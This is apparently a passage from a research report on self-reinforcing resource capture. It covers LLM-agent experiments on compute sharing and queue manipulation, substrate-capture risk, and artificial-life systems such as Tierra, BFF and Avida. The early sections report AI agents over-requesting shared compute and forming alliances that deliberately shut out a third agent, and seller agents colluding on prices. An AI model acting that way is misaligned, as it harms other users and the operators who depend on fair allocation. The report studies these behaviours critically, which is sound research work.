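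One version of the prompt told each agent to prioritize the quality of its own work over avoiding cuts, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The agents played five rounds and received a report on the allocations and the size of the cut after each. Huang and colleagues found that the server lost less capacity when the prompt put avoiding cuts first or left the goals unranked than when it put the agent's own work first. But no version eliminated the cuts. Some agents consistently did not lower their requests and relied on others to do so.

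For an agent that wants as much computing as possible, refusing is the right choice under this rule. If the other four ask for 4 each and one agent asks for 8, the total is 24, and the greedy agent receives 5.6 instead of 4 while the others drop to 2.8. If the other four are already asking for 8, an agent that cuts its own request to 4 receives only 1.2 instead of 2. To see that this holds in general, let R be the total that the others request and x the agent's own request. Under overload the agent receives

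400x / (x + R)²

which rises with x as long as x is smaller than R. No request can exceed 8, so whenever the total is above 20, the others together are asking for more than 12, and asking for more always pays.

A harsher cut for everyone would be a weak deterrent because it would reduce large and small requests in the same proportion. If the server raised 20 divided by the total to the power m instead of squaring it, an agent would gain from a larger request as long as its share of the total demand was below 1/m. With five equal agents, each has a share of one fifth, so each would still gain by asking for more at any m below 5.

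Self-interest explains the results under the prompt that put the agent's own quality first. It explains less when the prompt put avoiding cuts first, because an agent following that instruction had no reason to request a large share and hope the others would ask for less. Five requests for 4 teraflops each would have avoided cuts. But the agents made their requests separately and had no way to agree on shares. An agent that makes videos may also have assumed that it needed more than one that writes text. In the fishing games of Piatti and colleagues, too, groups that could not talk overused their resource more. The computing experiment doesn't separate poor coordination from greed, and with only three repetitions of each version, the ranking of the prompts is tentative.

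The rules also created no self-reinforcing loop. Each round began with the full 20 teraflops, so modest requests would have ended the overload at once, whatever had happened before. Only the agents could have created a loop, by responding to a cut with larger requests that caused a deeper cut, and the limit of 8 would soon have stopped it. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents can sustain over-use even with full information about its consequences, but not evidence of a metastable failure.

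### A queue that agents can reorder

The server cut every agent's request by the same factor, so no agent could use its share in one round to improve its position in the next. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues let agents that had already taken a turn influence who came next. Three agents, A, B and C, needed the same GPU, the type of processor on which most AI models run. Each agent's job had a 6-hour stage followed by a 4-hour stage, and neither stage could pause once it had started. GPU time cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24, and each stage had to fit within one price period. The three jobs needed 30 hours in total, so they could not all run at the lower price.

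Each agent began with $180, the price of a first stage at the cheap rate, and could not borrow. Finishing the first stage earned it $500. The queue started in the order A, B, C. An agent that finished a stage went to the back, but first it could "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. The guarantee was free in one version of the experiment and cost $80 in the other.

In four of six trials, A guaranteed C after its first stage. It never guaranteed B, and wrote that B was next in line anyway. In some trials A wrote that it was creating an ally to share the remaining cheap hours with. In others it saw no difference in its own profit and chose C to unsettle its competitors. C guaranteed A in four trials and B in the other two. In one log C reasoned that returning A's favor would strengthen their alliance and leave B unable to pay for its first stage.

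When guarantees were free, A and C tended to take turns until both had finished, which used up all 20 cheap hours. B's first stage then cost $900, and B had $180. When a guarantee cost $80, A and C guaranteed each other, but once A had finished its job, it had no reason to pay for C again. B moved to the front, and C never completed its second stage.

Huang and colleagues call this pattern *priority monopolization* and warn that it can leave jobs unfinished that an unmanipulated schedule would have completed. Under the rules of their experiment, however, an unmanipulated queue would complete no jobs. The three first stages take 18 hours at the lower price, and the remaining 2 are too few for a second stage. At the higher price a second stage costs $600, and each agent has $500. Huang and colleagues also note that an agent needs a guarantee or some other coordination to finish. The table compares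 the three cases. They did not run the plain queue, so its results are calculated from the rules.

| | Plain queue | Free guarantees, A and C allied | Guarantees at $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of stages | A, B, C | A, C, A, C | A, C, A |
| Cheap hours used | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Jobs finished | None | A's and C's | A's |
| Money left to A, B, C | $500, $500, $500 | $380, $180, $380 | $300, $180, $420 |

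Since nobody can ever afford the high price, these rules allow at most two finished jobs. Judged by finished jobs, the alliance therefore made the best possible use of the cheap hours, but it left B worse off. B would have completed its first stage and held $500 in the plain queue, but under the alliance it completed nothing and kept its initial $180. Counting only the first-stage payment, the three agents together end up with $560 less than in the plain queue, so the alliance is worthwhile for the group only if a finished job is worth more than $280.

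The fee did not help B either. When B reached the front of the queue, 4 cheap hours were left, and B's first stage needed 6. Under strict queue order, B could not start but still blocked C, which had the money for a 4-hour stage that would have fitted. So the fee cut the number of finished jobs from two to one, and the last 4 cheap hours went unused.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless report fewer monopolization failures with the fee. They count a run as a monopolization failure if some agent cannot finish while a smaller group has used up the entire cheap period. With the fee, A and C used only 16 of the 20 hours, so the run does not count even though two agents failed to finish. The plain queue does not count either, although all three agents fail. The measure tracks who used the cheap hours, so a designer who relied on it alone would prefer a queue in which no agent finishes.

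A fairer reading of the experiment is that agents with a tool for granting favors discovered, without being told to cooperate, that they could trade favors, and that the two agents who traded decided who would be left out. It is uncertain how often this would happen elsewhere, because six trials are few and the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. In a separate market experiment by Huang and colleagues, three sellers who could message one another raised their prices together, or kept them high, in one of five runs with a plain prompt. They did so in none of five runs when the prompt also included advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it included both that advice and a patient personality.

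### Influence that secures more influence

A's early place in the queue earned it $500 and the right to reorder the queue. C then returned A's favor, which gave A a second turn at the cheap rate. This was one cycle of a loop in which an early advantage leads to a larger one. The experiment stopped there because each agent had only one job. If A and C had kept receiving new jobs and new cheap hours, they could have gone on exchanging guarantees indefinitely, and B would never have earned the right to issue one.

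Such a continuing arrangement would be substrate capture, in which influence over the substrate secures more influence. The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), adds that the influence is disproportionate and that the resulting advantage persists and resists correction. The influence may be over how the substrate distributes rewards, the systems that verify agents' identities and past behaviour, or the conventions that newcomers have to follow.

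To meet this definition of capture, an agent's holding must give it control, and that control must add to its holding. An agent that uses 60% of a server's time hasn't captured anything if the scheduler allocates the next hour without regard to the last one. In the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, the only agent with a beam kept the other eleven out of its territory, but this wasn't capture because its apples didn't make the beam stronger. According to Reid and colleagues, the danger is greatest where agents can change the platforms and registries they use and persist long enough to accumulate resources. In the GPU queue, agents could change the rules but didn't persist that long.

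Reid and colleagues say that agents have not yet captured the infrastructure they use at any large scale. Their main example is a possible loop between capability and wealth. In a 2025 study of agents that negotiate with each other, Zhu and colleagues found that more capable agents obtained significantly better terms. Tomašev and colleagues extrapolated from this finding that a capable agent doing business in an open market might earn more money, buy more computing power with it, become more capable and then earn still more.

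Zhu and colleagues' experiments support only the link from capability to better terms. The other links are plausible, but each can fail. The money from a good deal belongs to the person or company that deployed the agent, who may spend it on something else. More computing power improves an agent only if the agent can use it. Many agents also run on models that a developer rents to anyone who pays, so a rival can buy the same improvement. Better terms also depend on being more capable than the other side, so if both sides upgrade, they may split the gains from trade much as before.

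Even with every link in place, the loop would not necessarily lead to capture. That depends on the growth exponent p. Let W be an agent's wealth, and suppose that its capability grows as W^a through the computing power it buys, while its profit on each dollar of business grows as capability to the power b. If the agent can put its whole wealth to work, the volume of business is proportional to W, and its wealth grows as

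dW/dt = k W × W^(ab) = k W^(1+ab)

so p is 1 + ab. Any positive effect of wealth on capability and of capability on profit then puts p above 1, and the growth law gives an advantage to size itself. But suppose the agent negotiates for a shop with a fixed number of customers. Extra wealth brings it better terms but no extra business, so its wealth grows as W^(ab). With diminishing returns at both steps, a and b are below 1 and so is p, which means that rivals coexist. The same negotiating skill could therefore lead to lock-in in one market and to stable competition in another.

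An exponent just above 1 also gives an incumbent little protection. If, for illustration, having ten times the wealth raised the profit on each dollar by 10%, ab would be about 0.04 and p about 1.04. A newcomer with 1% of the total wealth, against an incumbent with 99%, would then have to be only 21% more efficient to match the incumbent's percentage growth. At p = 1.5, it would have to be about ten times as efficient. The loop would shut out better rivals in practice only if p were well above 1, and the measurements of negotiation do not show whether it is.

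"The rich get richer" can describe a process in which the leader's share doesn't grow. If two agents with $100 and $200 both grow by 10%, the gap between them widens from $100 to $110, but their shares stay the same. This is growth with p = 1, under which a more efficient rival still eventually overtakes the leader.

The same test applies to reputation, another resource that Reid and colleagues suggest agents might capture. An agent with a good record attracts more customers, who leave more ratings, and Reid and colleagues expect this to entrench its position whatever its quality. If each rating attracts new customers at a constant rate, p is 1 and the better agent eventually wins, although catching up may take a long time. Quality stops mattering in the way they describe only if new customers increase more than proportionally with ratings. A marketplace that displayed only its five best-known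 agents might have that effect, since the sixth would get almost no customers and therefore almost no new ratings. The platform's ranking rule could then matter more than the agents' capability, and the operator can change that rule more easily than it could impose a levy or a ceiling on wealth.

Estimating p from existing markets would be difficult because efficient agents tend to be both large and fast-growing, so size would appear to speed up growth even if p were exactly 1. Experimenters could avoid this problem by randomly giving copies of the same model different starting budgets, then letting them trade and spend their profits on more computing power if they choose. If the richer copies grew by a higher percentage than the poorer ones, p would be above 1, and the size of the difference would indicate how much better a newcomer would have to be. Zhu and colleagues' finding can't replace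 this experiment because it concerns differences in capability, not differences in wealth between agents that are otherwise alike.

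## Programs that copy themselves and fill a shared memory

A program that copies itself uses processor time to write its own instructions into memory. If the computer then runs the copy as well, two programs are making copies instead of one. This feedback loop is much shorter than that of an agent that buys computing power, because the agent needs a seller and an owner who agrees to spend the money.

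### From Darwin to Tierra

In 1961 Victor Vyssotsky, Robert Morris and Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs invented Darwin, a game in which players wrote small programs for a reserved part of an IBM 7090's memory. An umpire program let the players' programs probe other locations, kill opponents and claim vacant memory for copies of themselves. The game lasted a few weeks, because Morris wrote a 44-instruction program that nobody could beat. The program stored the distance at which a probe had killed an enemy and started each new copy with a distance that had worked, so different lines of copies came to specialize in different enemies.

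In Core War, two programs share a circular memory, where the last cell is next to the first, and take turns executing one instruction each. Either can overwrite any cell without permission. A program loses when it has no valid instruction left to execute, usually because the other has written data over its code. The shortest program is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell and then runs from there, so it moves through the memory and overwrites each cell it reaches.

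In both games, people made the improvements between matches. The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) observed in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that Core War programs can replicate but are unlikely to evolve, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program. Some versions of Core War's language have only ten operations, but most instructions also contain one or two numbers that specify where to find data, which brings the total to about 100 billion different instructions. Ray built a simulated computer, Tierra, with a language that tolerates random changes better.

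### Tierra's design

Tierra's language has 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. A program that needs a number builds it in one of its processor's storage slots by flipping and shifting bits. Each instruction is five bits long, so flipping any bit produces another valid instruction.

Programs refer to memory addresses by pattern rather than by number. Ray borrowed this method, *addressing by template*, from protein molecules, which find one another by matching shapes. Two of the 32 instructions serve only as marks, 0 and 1. When the marks 0001 follow a jump instruction, the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110 and continues from there. A program's jumps therefore still work wherever it sits in memory, even if it gains or loses instructions.

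The shared memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only to its own block and to one other block it has requested for its offspring. It can read and execute any code in the soup, which later allowed the evolution of parasites that run other programs' copying code.

A circular queue, the *slicer*, gives each program in turn a short slice of processor time. A second queue, the *reaper*, frees memory once the soup is about 80% full by removing the program at the top. New programs enter at the bottom. A program that causes an error can move up a place, while one that succeeds at certain difficult instructions can move down, so the reaper tends to remove old and faulty programs first. It releases a program's memory but leaves the code there until another program overwrites it.

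The system deliberately introduces errors so that programs vary. It flips a random bit in the shared memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and it also flips a bit once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At the second rate, a program of 80 instructions has one copying error in every 12 to 31 offspring. Instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, for example by adding two instead of one.

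Ray wrote the first program, the *ancestor*, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of them marks. It finds the templates at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of that size. Then it copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. When it has finished, it executes the DIVIDE instruction, which gives the copy its own processor and stops the mother from writing to that block. The mother then requests another block and starts again.

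### How the memory fills

In Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ancestor program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. A soup that starts with one ancestor typically reaches the reaper's threshold after about 400,000 instructions, when it holds about 375 complete programs and their unfinished offspring.

Whether this growth is exponential depends on how time is measured. The real computer executes one instruction at a time, however many programs are waiting, so each new copy takes about as long to make as the last, and the population grows roughly linearly. But each program receives its time slices less often as the queue lengthens. Measured by the instructions a single program has executed, growth is exponential. The population doubles about every 800 instructions and goes from one program to 375 in between eight and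 nine doublings.

The slicer allocates processor time per program, so a type's share of that time matches its share of the population. This is the p = 1 case of the growth law, in which the type that copies itself using the least processor time should win. Once the reaper starts removing programs, every birth requires a death, and programs at first live just long enough to reproduce once.

To watch types compete without evolving, Ray switched mutation off and put programs of different lengths into the same soup. A program of 79 instructions eliminated one of 93 in about six million executed instructions. It took less than one million to eliminate a badly built program of 89, which needed about 40% more instructions than normal to replicate. But programs of 79 and 80 instructions settled into a small repeating cycle in which neither died out. Under the growth law, which removes all types at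 the same rate, the one that needs fewer instructions to replicate would eventually win. The reaper instead removes programs based on age and errors, which may explain the difference.

### Why short programs win, and when they do not

If every program gets an equal slice of processor time, a short program has an advantage because it has fewer instructions to copy. In Ray's runs, the 80-instruction ancestor had descendants with as few as 22 instructions. One 22-instruction program needed 146 processor cycles to replicate, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

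*Complex Structures* (Ray, 1995) examined eight runs with a revised instruction set and an 82-instruction ancestor. The programs ended at lengths between 23 and 43 instructions, depending on the run, and running them longer brought no significant further change. Several of the longer programs had evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to copy the next. The evolved programs copied two or three instructions before each check and jump, which takes more code but less time per instruction copied.

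The table compares the ancestor with two of the evolved programs. The last two columns show how fast each would replicate relative to the ancestor if all programs got equal slices and if slices were proportional to program length.

| Length | Cycles per copy | Cycles per instruction copied | Speed with equal slices | Speed with proportional slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 688 | 8.39 | 1 | 1 |
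| 43 | 143 | 3.33 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 95 | 3.96 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

The 24-instruction program would beat the 43-instruction one if every program got an equal slice of processor time, but would lose if slices were proportional to program length. The two came from separate runs and never competed, so this result is inferred from the processor time each needs to copy itself. Slices in those runs were equal, so only the total time per copy mattered, and by that measure the 43-instruction program was stuck at an inferior solution. Ray suggests that the longer programs were not simply stuck, because they copied more efficiently per instruction.

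The slicer can also give longer programs more than a proportional share of processor time. This setting, a single number in the scheduler, largely determined whether evolution favored small or large programs. In one run with a more than proportional share, Ray saw programs grow beyond 23,000 instructions. With proportional slices, programs stayed around 80 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then reached 400 to 800 within one or two million more.

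Program length fell fastest when one program in four mutated each generation. At twice that rate or more, programs accumulated errors faster than selection could remove them, and the populations often died out.

The programs in Tierra improve only through random faults and selection. They do not learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Nothing in Tierra calculates which change would make a program copy faster.

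Avida, which Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and Titus Brown began to develop in 1993, adds a reward for solving set tasks. Each program has its own memory and occupies one cell of a grid, so programs compete for cells instead of stretches of shared memory. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that a program that solves a task gets extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster with a built-in copy instruction. The reward raises a type's efficiency k in the growth law but leaves p at 1, because a program's bonus does not depend on how many others of its type there are.

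### Where the first copier comes from

Tierra and Avida normally start from a self-copying program that somebody wrote. In Amoeba, a system Andrew Pargellis presented in 1996, self-copying programs instead appeared among random strings of assembly-like instructions and went on to evolve.

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) also started from random strings, but let them rewrite one another. They filled a soup with 131,072 strings, called tapes, of 64 random bytes each. Their main language, BFF, is a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions in BFF, and the rest do nothing.

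In each interaction, the system picks two tapes at random, joins them into one 128-byte tape, and runs it from the beginning as a single program. The instructions move two heads along the tape, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or repeat a stretch of code. Program and data share the same tape, so execution can rewrite either half, including instructions that have not run yet. After a limited number of steps, the system cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup. An *epoch* is one round of interactions across the whole soup. The system never adds or removes a tape, and it does not score what the tapes do.

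A copier in this soup is a tape that, when it comes first in a pair, writes itself over the second, leaving two copiers. If every tape meets one partner per epoch and the copier succeeds whenever it comes first, the number of copiers at first grows by half each epoch. A single copier's descendants would then make up half the soup after about 30 epochs. Growth slows after that because copiers increasingly meet other copiers.

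In 40% of the runs, copiers took over within 16,000 epochs. Copiers still arose when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues switched off the background mutation, which otherwise changes a few random bytes each epoch, so the tapes can produce copiers from a random start just by rewriting one another.

To detect a takeover without inspecting every tape, the researchers devised a measure they call *high-order entropy*:

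high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − compressed size in bits per byte

Shannon entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs, and for completely random bytes it is 8 bits. The compressed size also reflects repeated sequences, which a compression program stores only once. A new soup of random bytes does not compress, so it scores about 8 − 8 = 0. A soup of all zeros also scores about 0, because both terms are close to zero. If the soup consists of copies of one tape whose 64 bytes are all different, its Shannon entropy is 6 bits and its compressed size is close to zero, so it scores nearly 6. The measure therefore rises when a complicated pattern fills the soup but not when a trivial one does. It cannot detect a copier that appears briefly and dies out.

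The same procedure did not produce copiers in every language. None arose in SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote SUBLEQ copiers by hand, but these were much longer than the ones that appear in BFF, which is probably why none arose on their own. Copiers did arise in Forth, another compact language, and in the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. When tapes lay on a grid and interacted only with nearby ones, copiers spread more slowly and different kinds coexisted for longer. A cluster of copiers on a grid can expand only at its edge, as in the molecular simulations of Kamimura and Kaneko.

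### Interaction or luck

Two of the researchers behind the 2024 experiments later revised part of their explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested whether interaction is an especially good way to find copiers, or whether random changes would find them just as easily. To do this, they had to recognize a copier before it spread. Their detector places a program in front of random bytes, runs the pair, and puts whatever is now in the second half in front of fresh random bytes. It continues for five generations in each of nine separate lines. A program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive in at least three of the lines.

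The table gives the average number of tapes tested to find one. In the last three rows, tapes do not interact, and each byte has a 1% chance of changing per round, close to the rate at which interactions change bytes in the soup.

| Source of new tapes | Tapes tested per copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Fresh tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh tapes, bytes as common as the soup writes them before a takeover | 1.7 million |
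| Fresh tapes, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Fresh tapes, half the bytes instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 |
| 1% mutation, all byte values equally likely | 440 million |
| 1% mutation, bytes as common as the soup writes them before a takeover | 19 million |
| 1% mutation, half the bytes instructions or the value 64 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because the two heads often need to start 64 positions apart for each byte to land in the same place on the partner's tape.

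Knierim and colleagues conclude that suitably tuned random mutation finds copiers at least as easily as interaction does. Their results support this, but interaction does search better than blind mutation. Untuned mutation at a similar pace needed almost 90 times as many tapes as the soup, and mutation with the soup's own byte frequencies needed nearly four times as many. At that pace, only the mixtures that the researchers designed using their knowledge of the language's useful bytes did better than the soup.

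A copier must interact with other tapes to take over, because it cannot overwrite a tape it never meets. Knierim and colleagues separated the appearance of copiers from their takeover by cancelling certain interactions. Some copy operations join bytes that no earlier operation had copied together, and repeated joining can build a long program from short pieces. The researchers cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set depth. Copiers still appeared, somewhat later under the strictest limits that allowed copying, but could not take over. When the researchers forbade all copying, tapes could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, but about 40% of runs still produced a copier within 50 million epochs.

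The first copier can therefore appear long before a takeover. It took 2.5 million interactions on average to appear, which would be about 38 epochs with 131,072 tapes. In the 2024 experiments, takeovers often took thousands of epochs or did not happen within 16,000. The comparison is rough because the later experiments used a dialect in which copying is easier, but the new detector also found copiers that died out before spreading far. An early copier is a single tape, and a partner that runs first may overwrite part of it.

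### Copiers that replace other copiers

The way programs copy themselves keeps evolving after the first takeover. Cicala and colleagues followed this process in a soup of 524,288 Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long and initially random. They divided the soup into 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to compute. In every epoch, a program that computed its polynomial correctly was certain to be selected for an interaction (unless the researchers also penalized it for running time), while one that failed had a 30% chance. A program that solved its task still had to copy itself to spread.

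The first copiers to dominate were long strings of paired instructions. Each pair wrote two bytes into the partner's memory, and copying needed all 32 bytes. Later, a second kind reliably replaced them. It used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory and takes only a few bytes to set up. The number of solved tasks fell while the first kind spread, because those copiers had no room for a solution themselves and overwrote programs that could solve tasks. The number recovered and grew once the LDIR copiers took over.

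Short copying code won here for a different reason than in Tierra. All tapes have the same length, so a program saves no memory by copying itself with fewer instructions. But a random mutation is less likely to hit short copying code, and Cicala and colleagues confirmed that LDIR copiers were more likely than longer copiers to still work after one, four or eight bytes were mutated. That advantage was enough for LDIR copiers to win even when solving tasks brought no benefit. When it did bring a benefit, they replaced the longer copiers faster because the bytes they left free could hold a solution.

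The researchers then removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language. Programs evolved a loop around another instruction, LDD, which copies one byte at a time. These programs took over consistently in runs with tasks, although much more slowly than the LDIR copiers had, but they had not fully taken over after ten million epochs in runs without tasks. Compact copying can therefore also evolve without LDIR, but it may need an additional advantage to do so in a reasonable time.

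### How much the designers built in

Ray built copying into Tierra. He wrote the self-copying ancestor, and the operating system provides free memory and a DIVIDE instruction. He did not write the 22-instruction programs or the unrolled loops, which appeared later. Tierra is therefore evidence about what happens to copiers once they exist, not about how they originate.

Nobody wrote a copier for the soups, but the designers supplied much of the machinery. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that *Computational Life* relies on a fixed interpreter, a program that reads and executes the bytes and never changes or wears out. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) develops a related criticism that programs in such systems copy a description of themselves, while the host system turns that description into something that acts.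 A copier on a tape only has to copy 64 bytes, whereas a living cell also has to reproduce the machinery that reads its genes.

The criticism limits the comparison with the origin of life. It matters less for shared computers, where programs always depend on a processor that somebody else provides. There, it is more useful to ask which features of the substrate allow self-copying programs to arise and spread.

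To spread, a copier needs memory that its copies can occupy. The soup has no free space, so a copier can spread only by writing over other programs. If the interpreter protected the second half of the joined tape, a copier could still form but would never multiply. Tierra does protect programs from being overwritten, but its operating system grants every request for a new block and removes old programs to make room, so copiers fill the memory anyway. Write protection stops copiers only when they have no other way to get memory.

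The other feature is a language in which some copiers are short. Knierim and colleagues mention a minimal copying program of only four bytes in BFF. A given four-byte sequence occurs in about one in 70 million random 64-byte tapes. This is not far from the 29 million they measured for fresh random tapes, and the difference could be due to several short sequences working. Tierra's shortest evolved copier, by contrast, has 22 instructions. There are about 10³³ possible strings of that length, so even if a trillion of them were copiers, a random search would need about 10²¹ attempts to find one.

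## Parasites on code and on credit

A *parasite* is a structure that grows by using another's code, memory or credit without contributing to it. In a shared memory, one program can run another's instructions without using them up. In Tierra, programs that could not copy themselves spread by running the copying code of other programs.

### A program without copying code

Tierra's ancestor program marks its own end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying code with 1100. A single flipped bit can turn 1100 into 1110. A program with this fault stops too early when it searches for its end, so it calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It then copies only those 45, which do not include the copying code.

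The short offspring still calls the copying code when it tries to reproduce, and its search for the pattern 1100 may lead to a neighbor. Programs in Tierra can run each other's code, so the offspring's processor uses the neighbor's instructions to copy the offspring's own 45 instructions, then returns to the offspring's code. Ray found that parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions of a run.

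The host loses no processor time, because the parasite uses its own. But the parasite is a little over half as long as the host, so with equal time slices it reproduces faster and takes up memory that hosts could have used. Any number of parasites can run the copying code, so it is not a common-pool resource, and they compete with their hosts only for memory and time.

### Why the host has to be common

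A parasite can reproduce only if a host is within reach. Ray usually limited the search to between 200 and 400 instructions. If the limit is 400 in each direction and the hosts are scattered at random through the 60,000 instructions of memory, about 2% of parasites would have no host within reach when there are 300 hosts, 37% when there are 75, and 82% when there are 15. A call that finds no copying code also counts as an error, which moves the parasite closer to removal.

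Ray observed that hosts and parasites rise and fall in cycles like those of the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey. If H is the number of hosts and P the number of parasites, the equations are

dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − dP

Here a is the hosts' own growth rate, b the damage done by parasites, c the parasites' success per host, and d their death rate. The parasite population grows at a rate of cH − d per parasite, so it increases only while there are more than d/c hosts. This is the growth law from the beginning of the report with p = 1 and an efficiency that depends on the number of hosts. The parasites' growth reinforces itself, but it also reduces the hosts they depend on, which recover when the parasites die off.

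### Resistance, takeover and cheating

Some hosts evolved resistance. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two programs of a 79-instruction type, and it reproduced briefly before dying out. The same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. In freely evolving runs, 79-instruction programs dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame host resistance. The one that Ray tested descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven others of unknown origin. It coexisted with the resistant host, but 14 other parasites of the same length could not invade, so the added length alone does not explain its success.

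Other hosts, which Ray calls *hyper-parasites*, evolved to profit from parasites. One had 80 instructions, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 of them. When a parasite called its copying code, the code sent the parasite's processor into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop measured the hyper-parasite again and stored its location and length in that processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites could also reproduce without parasites, so they survived after driving the parasites to extinction.

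A memory full of hyper-parasites is genetically uniform, so a program's neighbor probably has the same code. The 61-instruction programs that Ray calls social evolved to rely on this. To measure itself again, such a program jumped to a pattern at the end of the program just before it in memory, and execution continued from there into its own beginning. It could not reproduce without a similar neighbor, but it was 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because it used marks of three instructions instead of four.

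A new kind of parasite could exploit their cooperation. This 27-instruction program, which Ray calls a cheater, could sit between two social programs and intercept the processor as it passed from one to the other. The cheater stored its own location and length in the processor before passing it on, so the social program that received it copied the cheater.

Ray put chosen programs together to test whether some resisted parasites and whether other parasites could get around that resistance, but he explained the later forms mainly by reading their code. The code shows how each takeover works, but not how reliably one stage leads to the next.

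Parasites can also keep a community diverse. Ray started a soup with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths and no mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added a 45-instruction parasite to the same starting mixture, 15 of the 20 lengths and the parasite remained after 35 million instructions. The growth law at p = 1 predicts that one type will take over, but the parasite apparently slowed or prevented this. With one run of each kind, the size of the effect is uncertain.

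### Parasites that take the host's processor time

Avida's parasites take processor time directly from their hosts. They are a separate kind of program by design, and *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (2023) explains that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites. Researchers therefore cannot use Avida to study how parasitism begins, but they can run controlled experiments on how parasites affect their hosts.

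In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues let hosts obtain resources by computing any of nine logic functions. Hosts received no more for harder functions than for easy ones. A parasite could infect a host if both computed at least one of the same functions. It then took 80% of the host's processor cycles, leaving the rest for the host's own reproduction.

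The researchers measured a function's complexity by the minimum number of NAND operations it requires. NAND, which returns false only if both inputs are true, was the only logic operation in the programs' language. The simplest functions need one NAND operation, while the most complex, EQU, needs five. EQU tests whether two inputs are equal, and the shortest program that computes it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together.

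Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Every population began with a host that could compute only NOT, one of the simplest functions, and ran for about 8,000 generations, measured at the original host's speed. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the others. An earlier Avida experiment without parasites had a comparable result, with EQU evolving in 23 of 50 populations, but there the experimenters gave larger rewards for harder functions, which Zaman and colleagues did not do.

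Nothing in the rules makes complex functions protect hosts better than simple ones. A parasite that computes EQU infects an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. A host escapes by switching to a function that the parasites around it do not compute, which could in principle be an old one.

Hosts could no longer escape parasites by computing old functions, because the parasites still computed them. Zaman and colleagues call this the parasites' memory, although it consists only of the range of functions in the parasite population. A parasite needs to share only one function with a host to infect it, so parasites benefit from computing many functions and hosts from computing few. Parasites often computed four or five, while most hosts computed one. Once parasites covered the easy functions, hosts could escape mainly by computing harder ones.

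Several further experiments support this explanation:

- When the researchers allowed only one host type and one parasite type at a time, the parasites had little to gain from keeping old functions. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.
- When hosts started with EQU, they quickly switched to simpler functions, because these were new to the parasites. Complexity then leveled off well above that of populations without parasites.
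- When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that had never had any.

The researchers also tested whether the parasites had to respond to the hosts. In some runs, they fixed the mixture of parasite types at its halfway state. In others, they replayed the changing mixture from an earlier run, so the parasites changed, but not in response to the current hosts. In both cases, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than when hosts and parasites evolved together. The variety of parasites therefore explains part of the effect, and their response to the hosts explains much of the rest.

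Coevolution with parasites also changed the hosts' code, making mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step more than ten times as common as in hosts that evolved without parasites. Lineages that could switch quickly were more likely to survive the next parasite, so this code could spread even though selection could not favor it for its future usefulness.

### Rules that pay one another

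The parts of a single learning program can share credit instead of memory. If a program receives a reward after a long series of steps, it must determine which steps to strengthen. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a solution in which the program's parts pass credit to one another.

Holland's program consists of many if–then rules that communicate by posting messages. Each rule has a *strength*, a number that estimates its usefulness. When the conditions of several rules are met, each bids a fraction of its strength, and only the highest bidders act. More specific rules bid a larger fraction. A rule that acts loses the strength it bid, which goes to the rules whose messages met its conditions. If the environment gives a reward, all rules active at that moment share it equally.

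Suppose rule A sets up rule B, B sets up rule C, and C earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids 10% of it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one run | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| After two runs | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| After three runs | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

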